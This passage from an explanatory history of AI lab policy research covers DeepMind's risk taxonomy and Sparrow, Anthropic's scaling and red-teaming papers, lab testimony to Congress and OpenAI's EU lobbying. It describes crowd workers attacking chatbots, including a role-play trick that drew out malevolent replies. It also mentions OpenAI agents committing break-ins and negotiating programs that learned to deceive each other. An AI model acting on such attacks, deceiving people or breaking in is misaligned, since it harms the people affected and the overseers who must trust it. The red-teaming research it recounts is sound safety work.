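The first area of the taxonomy includes both toxic language and poor performance for some groups. A company that measured only toxicity could report success and miss the poor performance, so Weidinger and colleagues advised developers to reduce risks together instead of one at a time.

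Detoxification has since become easier to apply. *UniDetox* (2025) reduced toxicity in three models with a single batch of text produced using GPT-2, without adjusting the method for each model. However, any bias in that batch could pass to every model trained on it.

### Sparrow's rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., September 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained using the taxonomy. Sparrow answered factual questions and could support its answers with passages from Google Search. Weidinger, Gabriel, Isaac and several others worked on both the taxonomy and Sparrow.

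The model Sparrow was built on rarely produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to learn from. Instead, they looked for possible failures in the literature and took candidate risks from three areas of the taxonomy: discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. They wrote 23 short rules, including one that forbade threats and another that forbade Sparrow to claim feelings or opinions. A DeepMind lawyer advised on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice.

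They then paid participants to each try to make Sparrow break one rule and judge whether it had. The researchers used these judgments to train a model to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule, and used people's choices between answers to train another to predict which answers users prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for scoring well on both models. When people tried to make the resulting chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

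Raters applied specific rules more consistently than a general ban on harm. Their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for harm in general, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The general ban was still good for finding gaps in the rules. When participants tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no rule covered. All of these harms belonged to the taxonomy's areas of information hazards and misinformation, so the taxonomy had been broad enough, and the gaps came from the choice of which parts to turn into rules.

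The 8% figure is an average, and Sparrow did no better than the earlier models on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was partly because Sparrow could often find web pages that supported a medical answer or even a stereotype, and partly because DeepMind had collected less data on some upsetting subjects to protect its raters. The method therefore did little to prevent the most dangerous failing of the imagined medical chatbot.

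Rules of this kind apply only to harms that are visible in a single conversation. A chatbot could always obey the rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. To test for such patterns, Glaese and colleagues used questions with one answer that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it. A score of 0 means that a model favours neither, and a score of 1 means that it always follows the stereotype. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, training raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because Sparrow had become less willing to say it didn't know.

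Unlike DeepMind's earlier ethics papers, the Sparrow paper examined one of the company's own systems, and DeepMind published the unflattering results. Publishing them was easier because Sparrow was a research project. Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

### Whether to build such models at all

DeepMind's researchers were asking how to make large language models less harmful. In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues had asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether the models were getting too big. The "parrots" are programs that put words together according to probability, without understanding them.

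Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team when the paper was submitted to the FAccT conference in October 2020 (Sánchez García and Gasser, *Stochastic Parrots*). By the time it appeared, both had lost their jobs after a dispute that began with the paper. It lists Mitchell only as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a September 2021 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit Mitchell, along with three collaborators whom the published paper doesn't list as authors.

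Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider environmental impact first. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The people harmed by these emissions seldom benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

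They also argued that a larger collection of text isn't necessarily more varied. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. They therefore recommended that developers spend money on selecting and documenting their data, and collect only as much as they could document. Finally, they warned that people read meaning into fluent text, and so may trust a model that understands nothing and take its prejudices seriously.

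Weidinger and colleagues often cited Bender and colleagues' paper and agreed with much of it, particularly on training data. But they believed that every risk on their list had a feasible remedy, and they saw "tremendous potential" in language models. They mostly excluded the harms of training from their scope, including emissions, which Bender and colleagues had put first. The 2022 version did give a figure for Gopher, whose training emitted 380 tonnes, about the same as 300 return flights between London and New York for one passenger. It also listed larger models among the remedies for misinformation, though Weidinger and colleagues doubted that size alone would be enough.

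DeepMind's authors agreed that some applications, such as certain surveillance tools, might be unacceptable. But they chose not to weigh benefits against harms, so their taxonomy couldn't be used to decide whether to build a model like Gopher. A limit on undocumented data might well have stopped DeepMind from building Gopher.

Language models have become much more capable since 2021, which weakens the argument that researchers should have looked beyond larger models. The arguments about data and about who pays don't depend on that one.

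### Who decides what follows

The 2021 and 2022 lists don't rank the risks. A voice assistant with a woman's name and a program that helps someone write malware each get one entry. OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, by contrast, gave each hazard a rating and a decision. Weidinger and colleagues had some reason not to rank the risks, since people disagree about how to compare an insult with a lost job. But a company with limited staff has to choose where to start, and without a public ranking, outsiders can't tell whether it began with the worst risks or the ones cheapest to address.

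Weidinger and colleagues also asked who should decide when a model is safe enough. In 2021 they wanted many groups to help set the standard, but neither version of the taxonomy gave anyone outside the company a say in that decision. For the 2022 version, they relied on workshops among DeepMind's own researchers and a wide reading of existing research. They argued there that most of the responsibility fell on developers, partly because few outsiders could get access to the models. DeepMind had contributed to this by not releasing Gopher.

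The 2021 paper is also limited in scope. It left out dangers that depended on abilities several years away and referred readers to separate research on AI safety. Its category of malicious uses requires a person who means harm, so it has no obvious place for the break-ins by OpenAI's own agents that the company revealed in July 2026. The closest thing in the paper's list is a remark that two programs trained to negotiate had learned to deceive each other without being taught to.

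### Later catalogues and tests

Many organisations have since written lists of their own. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* gathers some of them. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes an MIT project that merged existing lists, starting from the 2022 taxonomy. The researchers chose it because other researchers often cited it, its categories were common in other lists, and its authors had updated it over several publications. They had to adapt its definitions to sort risks from other documents. Their final version added a seventh domain, which covers failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

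Researchers have also turned such lists into tests. The Do-Not-Answer benchmark is a set of questions that a model should refuse. One of its main headings, which covers discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, closely resembles DeepMind's 2021 wording. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) used the benchmark's categories to sort attacks from Anthropic's published red-teaming dataset. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a filter model that IBM based on its own list of risks, which checks both what users type and what a language model replies. Like Sparrow's rules, a filter that judges one exchange at a time can stop a threat but can't detect a bias that appears only over thousands of answers.

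In 2026, Brundage and his co-authors gave auditors four headings for AI risks. Most of DeepMind's 21 risks would fit under two of them, misuse and social harms. The other two, unintended AI behaviour and theft, mainly cover dangers that DeepMind's researchers had left out or barely mentioned.

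## Anthropic's first policy research, 2021 to 2022

Some of Anthropic's founders had spent years at OpenAI warning about powerful AI systems, but in 2021 they set out to build such systems at a new company. DeepMind's ethicists, by contrast, had joined a company that was already building them.

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). They included Clark, a co-founder, and Hernandez and Brown, who had measured compute and efficiency at OpenAI. Askell also joined. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round of investment.

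The founders said they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning, and they thought good safety research required building advanced models. In its funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) promised to spend the $124 million it had raised on "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that people could steer and understand. A recruiting message from the time, quoted in a critical forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asked for people who wanted to combine safety research with scaling up models "while thinking about societal impacts". Policy research was therefore part of the plan from the start, but the plan also required Anthropic to build the kind of system its policy researchers worried about. The post asked whether Anthropic would try to make everyone pause if alignment turned out to be hard. In June 2026, when it was one of the leading AI companies,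 Anthropic did call for a coordinated way to pause.

Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In 2023 they said they would also hand control of the board to a group of experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues published Anthropic's first big policy paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that large models are predictable on average but unpredictable in detail, and that this combination is bad for safety.

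The scaling laws are the predictable part. A model's loss, or prediction error, falls by roughly the same fraction each time developers multiply the compute by ten, provided they increase the data and the number of parameters to match. A lower loss usually means better results across a wide range of tasks.

A model's performance on a single task can be harder to predict than its average performance. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather forecasting, where a forecaster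 can be confident about a season's average temperature and still be wrong about a particular day.

They said that such jumps had occurred in only a minority of the tasks they had seen, but were not especially rare, and that nobody knew when or why they happened. Harmful skills can also appear this way, and tests on a small model would not reveal them.

### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. A test that accepts only a perfectly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. When they gave partial credit, the improvement on arithmetic looked smooth.

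The addition figures show how this could work. If the answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *q*³. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to values of *q* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. On this simplified account, the models were getting better at addition all along, but their accuracy on whole sums stayed low until they got most digits right.

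Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, replied in 2024 that some abilities still appear suddenly under smoother measures. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level.

The Stanford argument is a good reason not to treat sudden jumps in ability as mysterious. It matters less for policy than it may seem, because a person who needs a correct sum or a working program has little use for one that is two-thirds right. A government that gave models partial credit on tests might see a dangerous ability coming, but only if it already knew which ability to test for.

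### Abilities nobody looked for

Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment on that problem. They took the COMPAS data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked Anthropic's own language models to predict who would reoffend. The researchers chose this task, which the models were not designed to do, because they thought nobody should use language models for it.

Larger models predicted reoffending more accurately. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included it. The model made fewer false accusations overall, wrongly flagging 30% of the Black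 defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% for COMPAS. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the dataset contains errors, so the results are weak evidence about real courts. They are better evidence that a developer can sell a model without knowing it has a skill like this.

### Why companies build them anyway

Ganguli and colleagues thought companies were willing to develop large models, despite how hard they are to foresee, because some of their behavior is predictable. Most research projects have an open-ended cost and an uncertain return. Scaling laws let a company calculate roughly what a given improvement will cost, and if its product gets better as loss falls, it can estimate the return too. A search company, for example, doesn't need to know which queries will improve, only that they will on average.

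They listed two other motives, scientific curiosity and prestige, since a large model advertises a company and helps it hire. The barriers were money, engineering talent, unsolved safety problems and the lack of any agreed standard for a safe release. The motives seemed to outweigh the barriers. About a year after GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced models of similar size, while the best models academics could freely download were ten to a hundred times smaller.

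All of this applied to Anthropic, which had raised its money on the strength of the same trend, and parts of the paper read like an explanation of why the company existed. But the paper correctly predicted that over the next few years many more developers would have strong reasons to release ever larger models. ChatGPT came out nine months later.

Some of the remedies, including outside audits and government monitoring, were familiar from the authors' time at OpenAI. The most concrete was publicly funded computing for academics, which Clark also argued for in the Senate later that year. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, whereas training a model like GPT-3 cost $1 million to $10 million. They also suggested that a company could elect directors to represent civil society or academia, or set up an oversight body that could criticise it in public.

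### Who did the work

Clark, Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote the paper, though thirty people signed it. Clark drafted the arguments about motives and remedies. Ganguli, who came from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, ran the main experiments. Hernandez compared the compute used by universities and companies. Liane Lovitt advised on how to make the paper useful to policymakers, and the engineers trained the models.

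OpenAI's policy staff had also worked next to engineers, but their papers on cooperation and verifiable claims contained no experiments on OpenAI's models. Clark's group at Anthropic put the policy argument and the experiment in the same paper. The group tested a claim about scale on a series of models that differed mainly in size, which hardly anyone outside a lab could do in 2022. Outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same models because Anthropic had not released them.

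### Forty thousand attacks

The paper had recommended that developers attack their own models and publish what they learned, and Anthropic did so six months later. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowd workers to make a chatbot say something harmful.

Each worker held a conversation with the chatbot, usually of up to four turns. At every turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. The researchers used the large set of paired replies to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. They did not define "harmful" and let the workers decide what it meant.

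The workers did not know which of 12 chatbots they were attacking. There were three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

| Type | How it worked | Effect of size on the harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model shown one sample conversation | Flat |
| Prompted | The same model shown 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and offered the two that scored as least harmful | Flat |
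| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trained to write replies that score well | Harder to attack as it grew |

The RLHF result was the encouraging one because it suggested that this training might work better on bigger models. The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, but largely because their replies were evasive. The prompted chatbots were no safer than the plain ones, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier research.

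But the improvement depends on the measure, as it does with the addition tests. Larger RLHF models looked safer on the harmlessness score, which the researchers had trained them to raise. When the workers rated their own success, there was no clear trend with size. The two measures usually agreed, but only loosely. Agreement between people was also limited. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, four people rating the same attacks reached 0.32, or 0.49 if they only had to say whether the attack had worked.

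The attack data also had limitations. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some used a template to produce insults quickly because they were paid by the task. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained on code. The researchers couldn't tell whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff found a trick missing from the dataset, asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character.

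### Publishing the attacks

Anthropic released the dataset, and Ganguli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against doing so in an unusually frank appendix. Other researchers could use the data to build filters and study how attacks work, and not all of them could afford to collect it themselves. The crowd workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing had cost at least ten times as much. Ganguli's team also thought that publishing suited a public benefit corporation. But someone could use the same data to train a deliberately harmful model. Two months earlier, an independent researcher had trained one on posts from the forum 4chan. The appendix also listed bad press for Anthropic as a drawback.

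Anthropic's researchers consulted some academics and people at three other companies about releasing their red-team data. Most favoured release, but the researchers complained that they had in effect decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Salesforce had taken a similar question to the Partnership on AI's staff in 2019 and received a list of further questions. The decision to release the data seems to have been sound, since the attacks were mostly crude, the models were not on sale, and researchers elsewhere have used the data since.

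The work was divided much as it was for the first paper. Lovitt interviewed professionals who had worked to protect staff exposed to harmful content at major technology companies. Drawing on their advice and on published research, the team warned workers clearly, let reviewers skip upsetting conversations and surveyed how they felt. Lovitt also wrote the document describing the dataset and developed the policy proposals with Clark and Ganguli. Alignment researchers trained the models and used the attacks to make later ones safer, so the policy staff helped build the product as well as assess it.

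### The societal impacts team after 2022

Ganguli went on to lead the societal impacts team. Field (2025), in the Verge profile *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, traced his interest to a night in May 2020 when he read OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and worried about where the trend would lead. By December 2025 the team had nine people. Ganguli told The Verge that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to keep quiet about, and to share them with the public as well as Anthropic's leaders. Field wrote that no big competitor had a direct equivalent, although OpenAI's Policy Research team had done similar work in 2022.

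The team has shifted from studying what models might do to studying how people use them. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page listed 25 articles, including an analysis of how much independence people give AI agents, based on millions of interactions. Shevlane had complained that OpenAI never published this kind of analysis for GPT-3. Anthropic has also run a pilot that gave outside researchers access to usage data, but only in aggregate, so they still had to trust the company about the underlying data.

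The largest study used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes a technical support specialist who was laid off and replaced by an AI system, and a freelancer whom Claude helped get a correct diagnosis after nine years. Everyone interviewed already used Claude and had accepted an invitation, so the results can't be taken to represent the public's views. Anthropic has also used the study to help its image. In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei's paragraph on the interviews mentions four users, all pleased or hopeful.

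In March 2026 the team became part of the Anthropic Institute, along with a group of economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit. The red team recently used Claude to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser and then tested whether Claude could exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. One was Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, as The Verge reported.

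Anthropic kept lobbying separate from policy research. It announced at the same time that it was expanding its public policy team, which promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls, and that the team would open an office in Washington. OpenAI had separated research from lobbying by 2022. Clark, who once did both, now runs only research.

In May 2026 the institute published its agenda, which covers the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. Anthropic (2026) justified doing this work inside the company by extending its founders' argument that safety researchers need close contact with the most advanced systems. Clark had made a similar argument about GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI's policy team was small.

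## How the labs dealt with governments before 2023

Before 2023 the same few people often did both research and lobbying, which Anthropic now keeps separate. Clark gave evidence to the US Congress at least four times between 2018 and 2022. The labs also answered official consultations, took seats on advisory bodies and talked to officials in private. In 2022 OpenAI asked the European Union to change its draft AI Act, in a paper that became public the following year.

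### Before Congress

The best-documented hearings were these:

| Date | Committee | Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | House Oversight (information technology) | Clark, OpenAI | Talks on ethical norms, more doctoral places, an agency to measure AI |
| 26 June 2018 | House Science (two subcommittees) | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Measurement of AI progress |
| 13 June 2019 | House Intelligence | Clark, OpenAI | Research on detecting fake media, labels on social media |
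| 26 June 2019 | House Science | Clark, OpenAI | Government tests for bias, openness about federal purchases of AI, research funding |
| 29 September 2022 | Senate Commerce | Clark, Anthropic | Public computing for academics, more testing by NIST |

In April 2018 Clark argued that researchers, companies and officials should first agree on ethical norms. Lawmakers could later use the norms as templates and might avoid "reactive regulation". According to FedScoop, he told the members that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient". He also wanted the government to fund more doctoral students, including foreign ones. The University of California, Berkeley admitted 46 of 2,229 applicants for AI doctorates in 2018, compared with 13 of 474 in 2011. More graduates would have helped universities and the companies hiring them, such as OpenAI.

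Clark suggested giving the job of measurement to NIST, or reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He told the members that they would get the most correct view of AI by studying it themselves, however well-meaning the witnesses were.

Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief technology officer, repeated the request two months later. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he compared the 300,000-fold growth in training compute to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years. He expected the growth to continue for five more years with proven hardware, which would extend the battery's life to 100 million years. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2023 were hundreds of times smaller than his forecast implied.

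Brockman also said that OpenAI could not confidently rule out AGI in the near term. Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, told the same hearing that AGI was unlikely for decades, if ever. Brockman's view has held up better. Clark had taken part in the GAO's study of AI, so the agency had consulted OpenAI and still reached its own conclusion.

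At the Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing on deepfakes, Clark presented GPT-2's staged release as a practice that OpenAI was trying to spread to other developers. He suspected that governments would eventually want large-scale regulation, but thought they should first give the public better information. Social media companies could confirm that a video came straight from a phone's camera, and label everything else as of unknown origin. Editing software could keep a log of changes. To stop synthetic-voice scams, he suggested making it harder for criminals to fake their phone numbers.

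These were practical ideas, but most of the work would have fallen on Facebook, YouTube and the telephone companies, and little on the models' developers. Clark's reason was that the same techniques had too many good uses to restrict without stifling research.

### The Science Committee, June 2019

Clark returned to the House to testify 13 days later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this testimony as that of its "Non-Resident Research Fellow", so someone who found it there could mistake it for the work of an academic.

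The official record of the hearing shows that the chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced Clark as OpenAI's policy director and mentioned his Georgetown fellowship second. Clark's written statement has OpenAI's name on every page and does not mention Georgetown. Even CSET's copy begins with Clark explaining that he was drawing on his work at OpenAI. Later witnesses have also had two affiliations. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) listed both his job as Anthropic's head of national security and his fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

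In a footnote to his statement to the committee, Clark explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI did not sell products and so had no business that regulation could hurt. This was true at the time, but OpenAI had already set up its capped-profit company in March. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, and within a year OpenAI was selling access to its models, which made the footnote out of date.

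Clark mainly argued that AI had become "good enough" for companies to use widely, and that people should ask whom it was good enough for. Image recognition systems, for example, recognized products from rich countries well but did badly on those from poor countries. He wanted the government to continually test AI systems on the market for bias, perhaps through NIST, and to disclose which ones federal agencies bought. He also asked for a publicly funded equivalent of weather forecasting for AI, an idea he later developed into a monitoring proposal with Whittlestone.

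Two other witnesses wanted much more. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute asked Congress to require impact assessments before anyone bought or used an AI system, to make companies waive trade secrecy when it blocked oversight, and to protect whistleblowers. Joy Buolamwini, one of the researchers behind Gender Shades, proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, which she said would raise more than $4 billion for public-interest research free of conflicts of interest. She said an Amazon vice-president had made false statements to discredit her work after she published tests showing racial and gender bias in one of the company's products.

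The difference was clearest when Roger Marshall, a Republican from Kansas, asked how to get developers to make products safe if customers might not notice the benefit. Clark suggested benchmarks, competitions such as a contest for the least biased system, and teaching developers some ethics. Whittaker said that companies should be liable for the harm they caused. Clark's three spoken recommendations would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything, and he conceded later in the hearing that they were "necessary but not sufficient".

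When Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey asked how AI would change employment, he replied that the data did not exist and that the country needed a proper study before deciding what to teach children.

### Advisory seats, consultations and private talks

When Clark testified to the Senate in September 2022, he was a co-founder of Anthropic and a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. He also co-chaired a group of experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Regulators often start from existing definitions, and the group devised a way for governments to classify AI systems by features such as the people they affect, the data they use and the tasks they do.

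Clark told the senators that training a frontier model cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, so only a few developers, mostly private, could do it. He supported the National AI Research Resource, then still a proposal, to bring universities close enough to the frontier to check the safety of the companies' systems, though not to the frontier itself. He also suggested that NIST send out fact-finding teams to learn which tests the field most needed. NIST had set a good precedent after Gender Shades, when it made its facial recognition tests much more detailed.

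Clark based part of his case on rivalry with China. He pointed out that Huawei had produced the first public replication of GPT-3, in April 2021, and that a group linked to Tsinghua University had produced the best openly available language model. Public tests would also have been useful to Anthropic, which tried to use every outside test it could find. Clark said the company "can't get enough of them".

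The labs also took part in consultations. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) was evidence submitted to a British review of the country's computing needs. Two of its five authors, Clark and Jared Mueller, worked for Anthropic, and the others came from Cambridge and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. DeepMind gave written evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into AI, and members of the Lords committee visited the company on 13 September 2017 (*Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). DeepMind launched its public ethics unit less than three weeks later.

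Private talks are the hardest contacts to judge because they usually leave no transcript. Clark told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that every legislator's aide he had met wanted more to read about AI, and he recommended newsletters like his own as a way to make friends with them. He also thought AI researchers should talk to the armed forces more, despite the risk of giving away sensitive information. He argued that researchers who refused would have no influence over safety when the United States and China began to build autonomous drone swarms. CSET records that he took part in events with the Army Cyber Institute.

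### The paper OpenAI sent to Brussels

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. In 2022 the EU had not decided how to regulate general-purpose systems like GPT-3, which can write poems or sort job applications. A company might build such a system without knowing how its customers would use it.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told EU officials about the proposed AI Act. Three OpenAI staff met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official with knowledge of the meeting complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September, OpenAI sent Commission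 and Council officials a seven-page paper setting out its views on that question.

In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", though people could use it in high-risk ways. The draft exempted developers who explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think that someone might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse, because those who studied it would lose the exemption. It proposed to exempt developers who banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

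This is a good objection, and the replacement was better written than the draft. It also closely described what OpenAI was already doing, and it did not require any outsider to check the quality of the assessments. The company called its approach "industry-leading" and cited the best practices it had published that June, which were too vague to test.

The rest of the paper dealt with narrower points. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted, though not everything:

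| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No automatic high-risk status | Gives them no such status, but sets separate duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
| Text and images that could pass as human work | Rely on disclosure rules | Relies on disclosure rules |
| Safety updates | No new assessment for changes that reduce risk | Has no general exemption, but spares changes planned in the first assessment |
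| Hiring and education | Cover systems that make decisions, not those that draft job adverts or exam questions | Exempts many systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks |

Under the separate duties, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The stricter duties would not apply to GPT-3, since OpenAI trained it with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The legislators therefore more or less agreed with OpenAI about GPT-3, but disagreed with it about leaving later models to their developers' judgment.

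It is unclear how much of this was due to OpenAI. Google had made similar arguments to the Commission that summer, and Microsoft had co-signed an industry letter saying that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, as TIME reported. OpenAI's position was milder than the letter's. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". But Perrigo was writing about the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate. Negotiators later added to the duties of the largest developers.

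The paper fits awkwardly with the work of OpenAI's researchers. In 2020 Brundage and his co-authors had written that developers' promises needed outside evidence and that regulation would be necessary. Two years later the company cited its own safeguards as a reason for lighter regulation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised the paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate", and asked why OpenAI would not let the EU make the practices it boasted of a legal minimum. This was a little unfair, because the paper's proposed wording would have made some of those practices a condition of the exemption. But OpenAI sent the paper privately to officials, with no individual's name on it, whereas its researchers had published their views for anyone to criticise.

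### Expert help or early influence

Governments needed help with AI because, as Clark wrote in 2019, they lacked enough technical staff to talk to companies in detail. He also told the Science Committee that the existing data on AI came from an industry with "its own biases". He repeatedly asked officials to hire people who could prove him wrong, which a lobbyist who wanted them to depend on him would be unlikely to do. In January 2024, during another round of meetings in Congress, he told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "honest brokers" who generated information and passed it on. OpenAI also said that EU policymakers had asked for its views.

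The witnesses' requests support the other reading. They mainly asked Congress for measurement, money, tests and norms, which would have suited developers without binding them. They also supplied some of the facts that legislators used. At the June 2019 hearing, Don Beyer of Virginia repeated OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure and the 12-fold figure for Moore's law that the company later corrected.

Clark already preferred norms to early regulation in April 2018, when OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit, so commercial interest can't fully explain the preference. The testimony looks to me mostly like expert help from people who also had a stake in the subject. The EU paper was lobbying, some of it well argued. By then OpenAI had customers, and the changes it wanted would have spared it specific costs. Clark had more or less predicted this in his footnote, since he thought companies with a business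 to protect had good reason to be cautious with governments.

The labs now deal with governments on a larger scale. In 2022 OpenAI sent three people to its first meeting with the Commission. By September 2026 it was hiring one person to run its policy work in the north-eastern United States, another for the south-east and a third for state cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. The new hires came from Amazon, Meta and the security industry, and the north-eastern one is a daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. Chris Lehane, who leads the lobbying, wants large states to pass similar laws that together amount to a national standard, and Axios credits OpenAI with influencing those of California and New York. The companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In 2025 Brockman, who asked Congress for better measurement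 in 2018, helped to launch a political fund backed by more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

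## Company interests and the independence of the research

The EU officials who read OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act knew that a company was arguing its own case. Readers expect research to follow the evidence, but the labs' policy researchers also had a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected what they wrote.

### Four ways to bend research

Critics use the term "industry bias" for research agendas that drift towards a sponsor's interests and, in worse cases, for results that a sponsor distorts or suppresses, according to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020). A company that employs the researchers and also owns the systems they study can influence their work in at least four ways:

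| What the company influences | How it happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Researchers study what helps the company, or at least does it no harm | Counts of what company and outside researchers study |
| Framing | A paper plays down a problem, or presents it as one the company can fix | Drafts compared with published versions |
| Review before publication | Managers change, delay or block a paper | Internal messages, review rules and staff accounts |
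| Access to models and data | The company decides who can test what, and what they can disclose | Contracts, refused requests, and results from people who didn't need permission |

Outsiders can count the topics that papers cover, but companies hold most of the other evidence of their influence on research, and a paper that managers block may leave no public trace. Research can favour a company even when the researchers are honest. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, pointed to studies of company-funded drug trials. The trials can be well designed and still favour the sponsor overall, because companies choose which results to publish and how to interpret them. Medical researchers could show this because they had many trials to compare. AI policy papers rarely address the same question, so critics have had to rely on funding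 records, leaks and resignations.

### The comparison with tobacco

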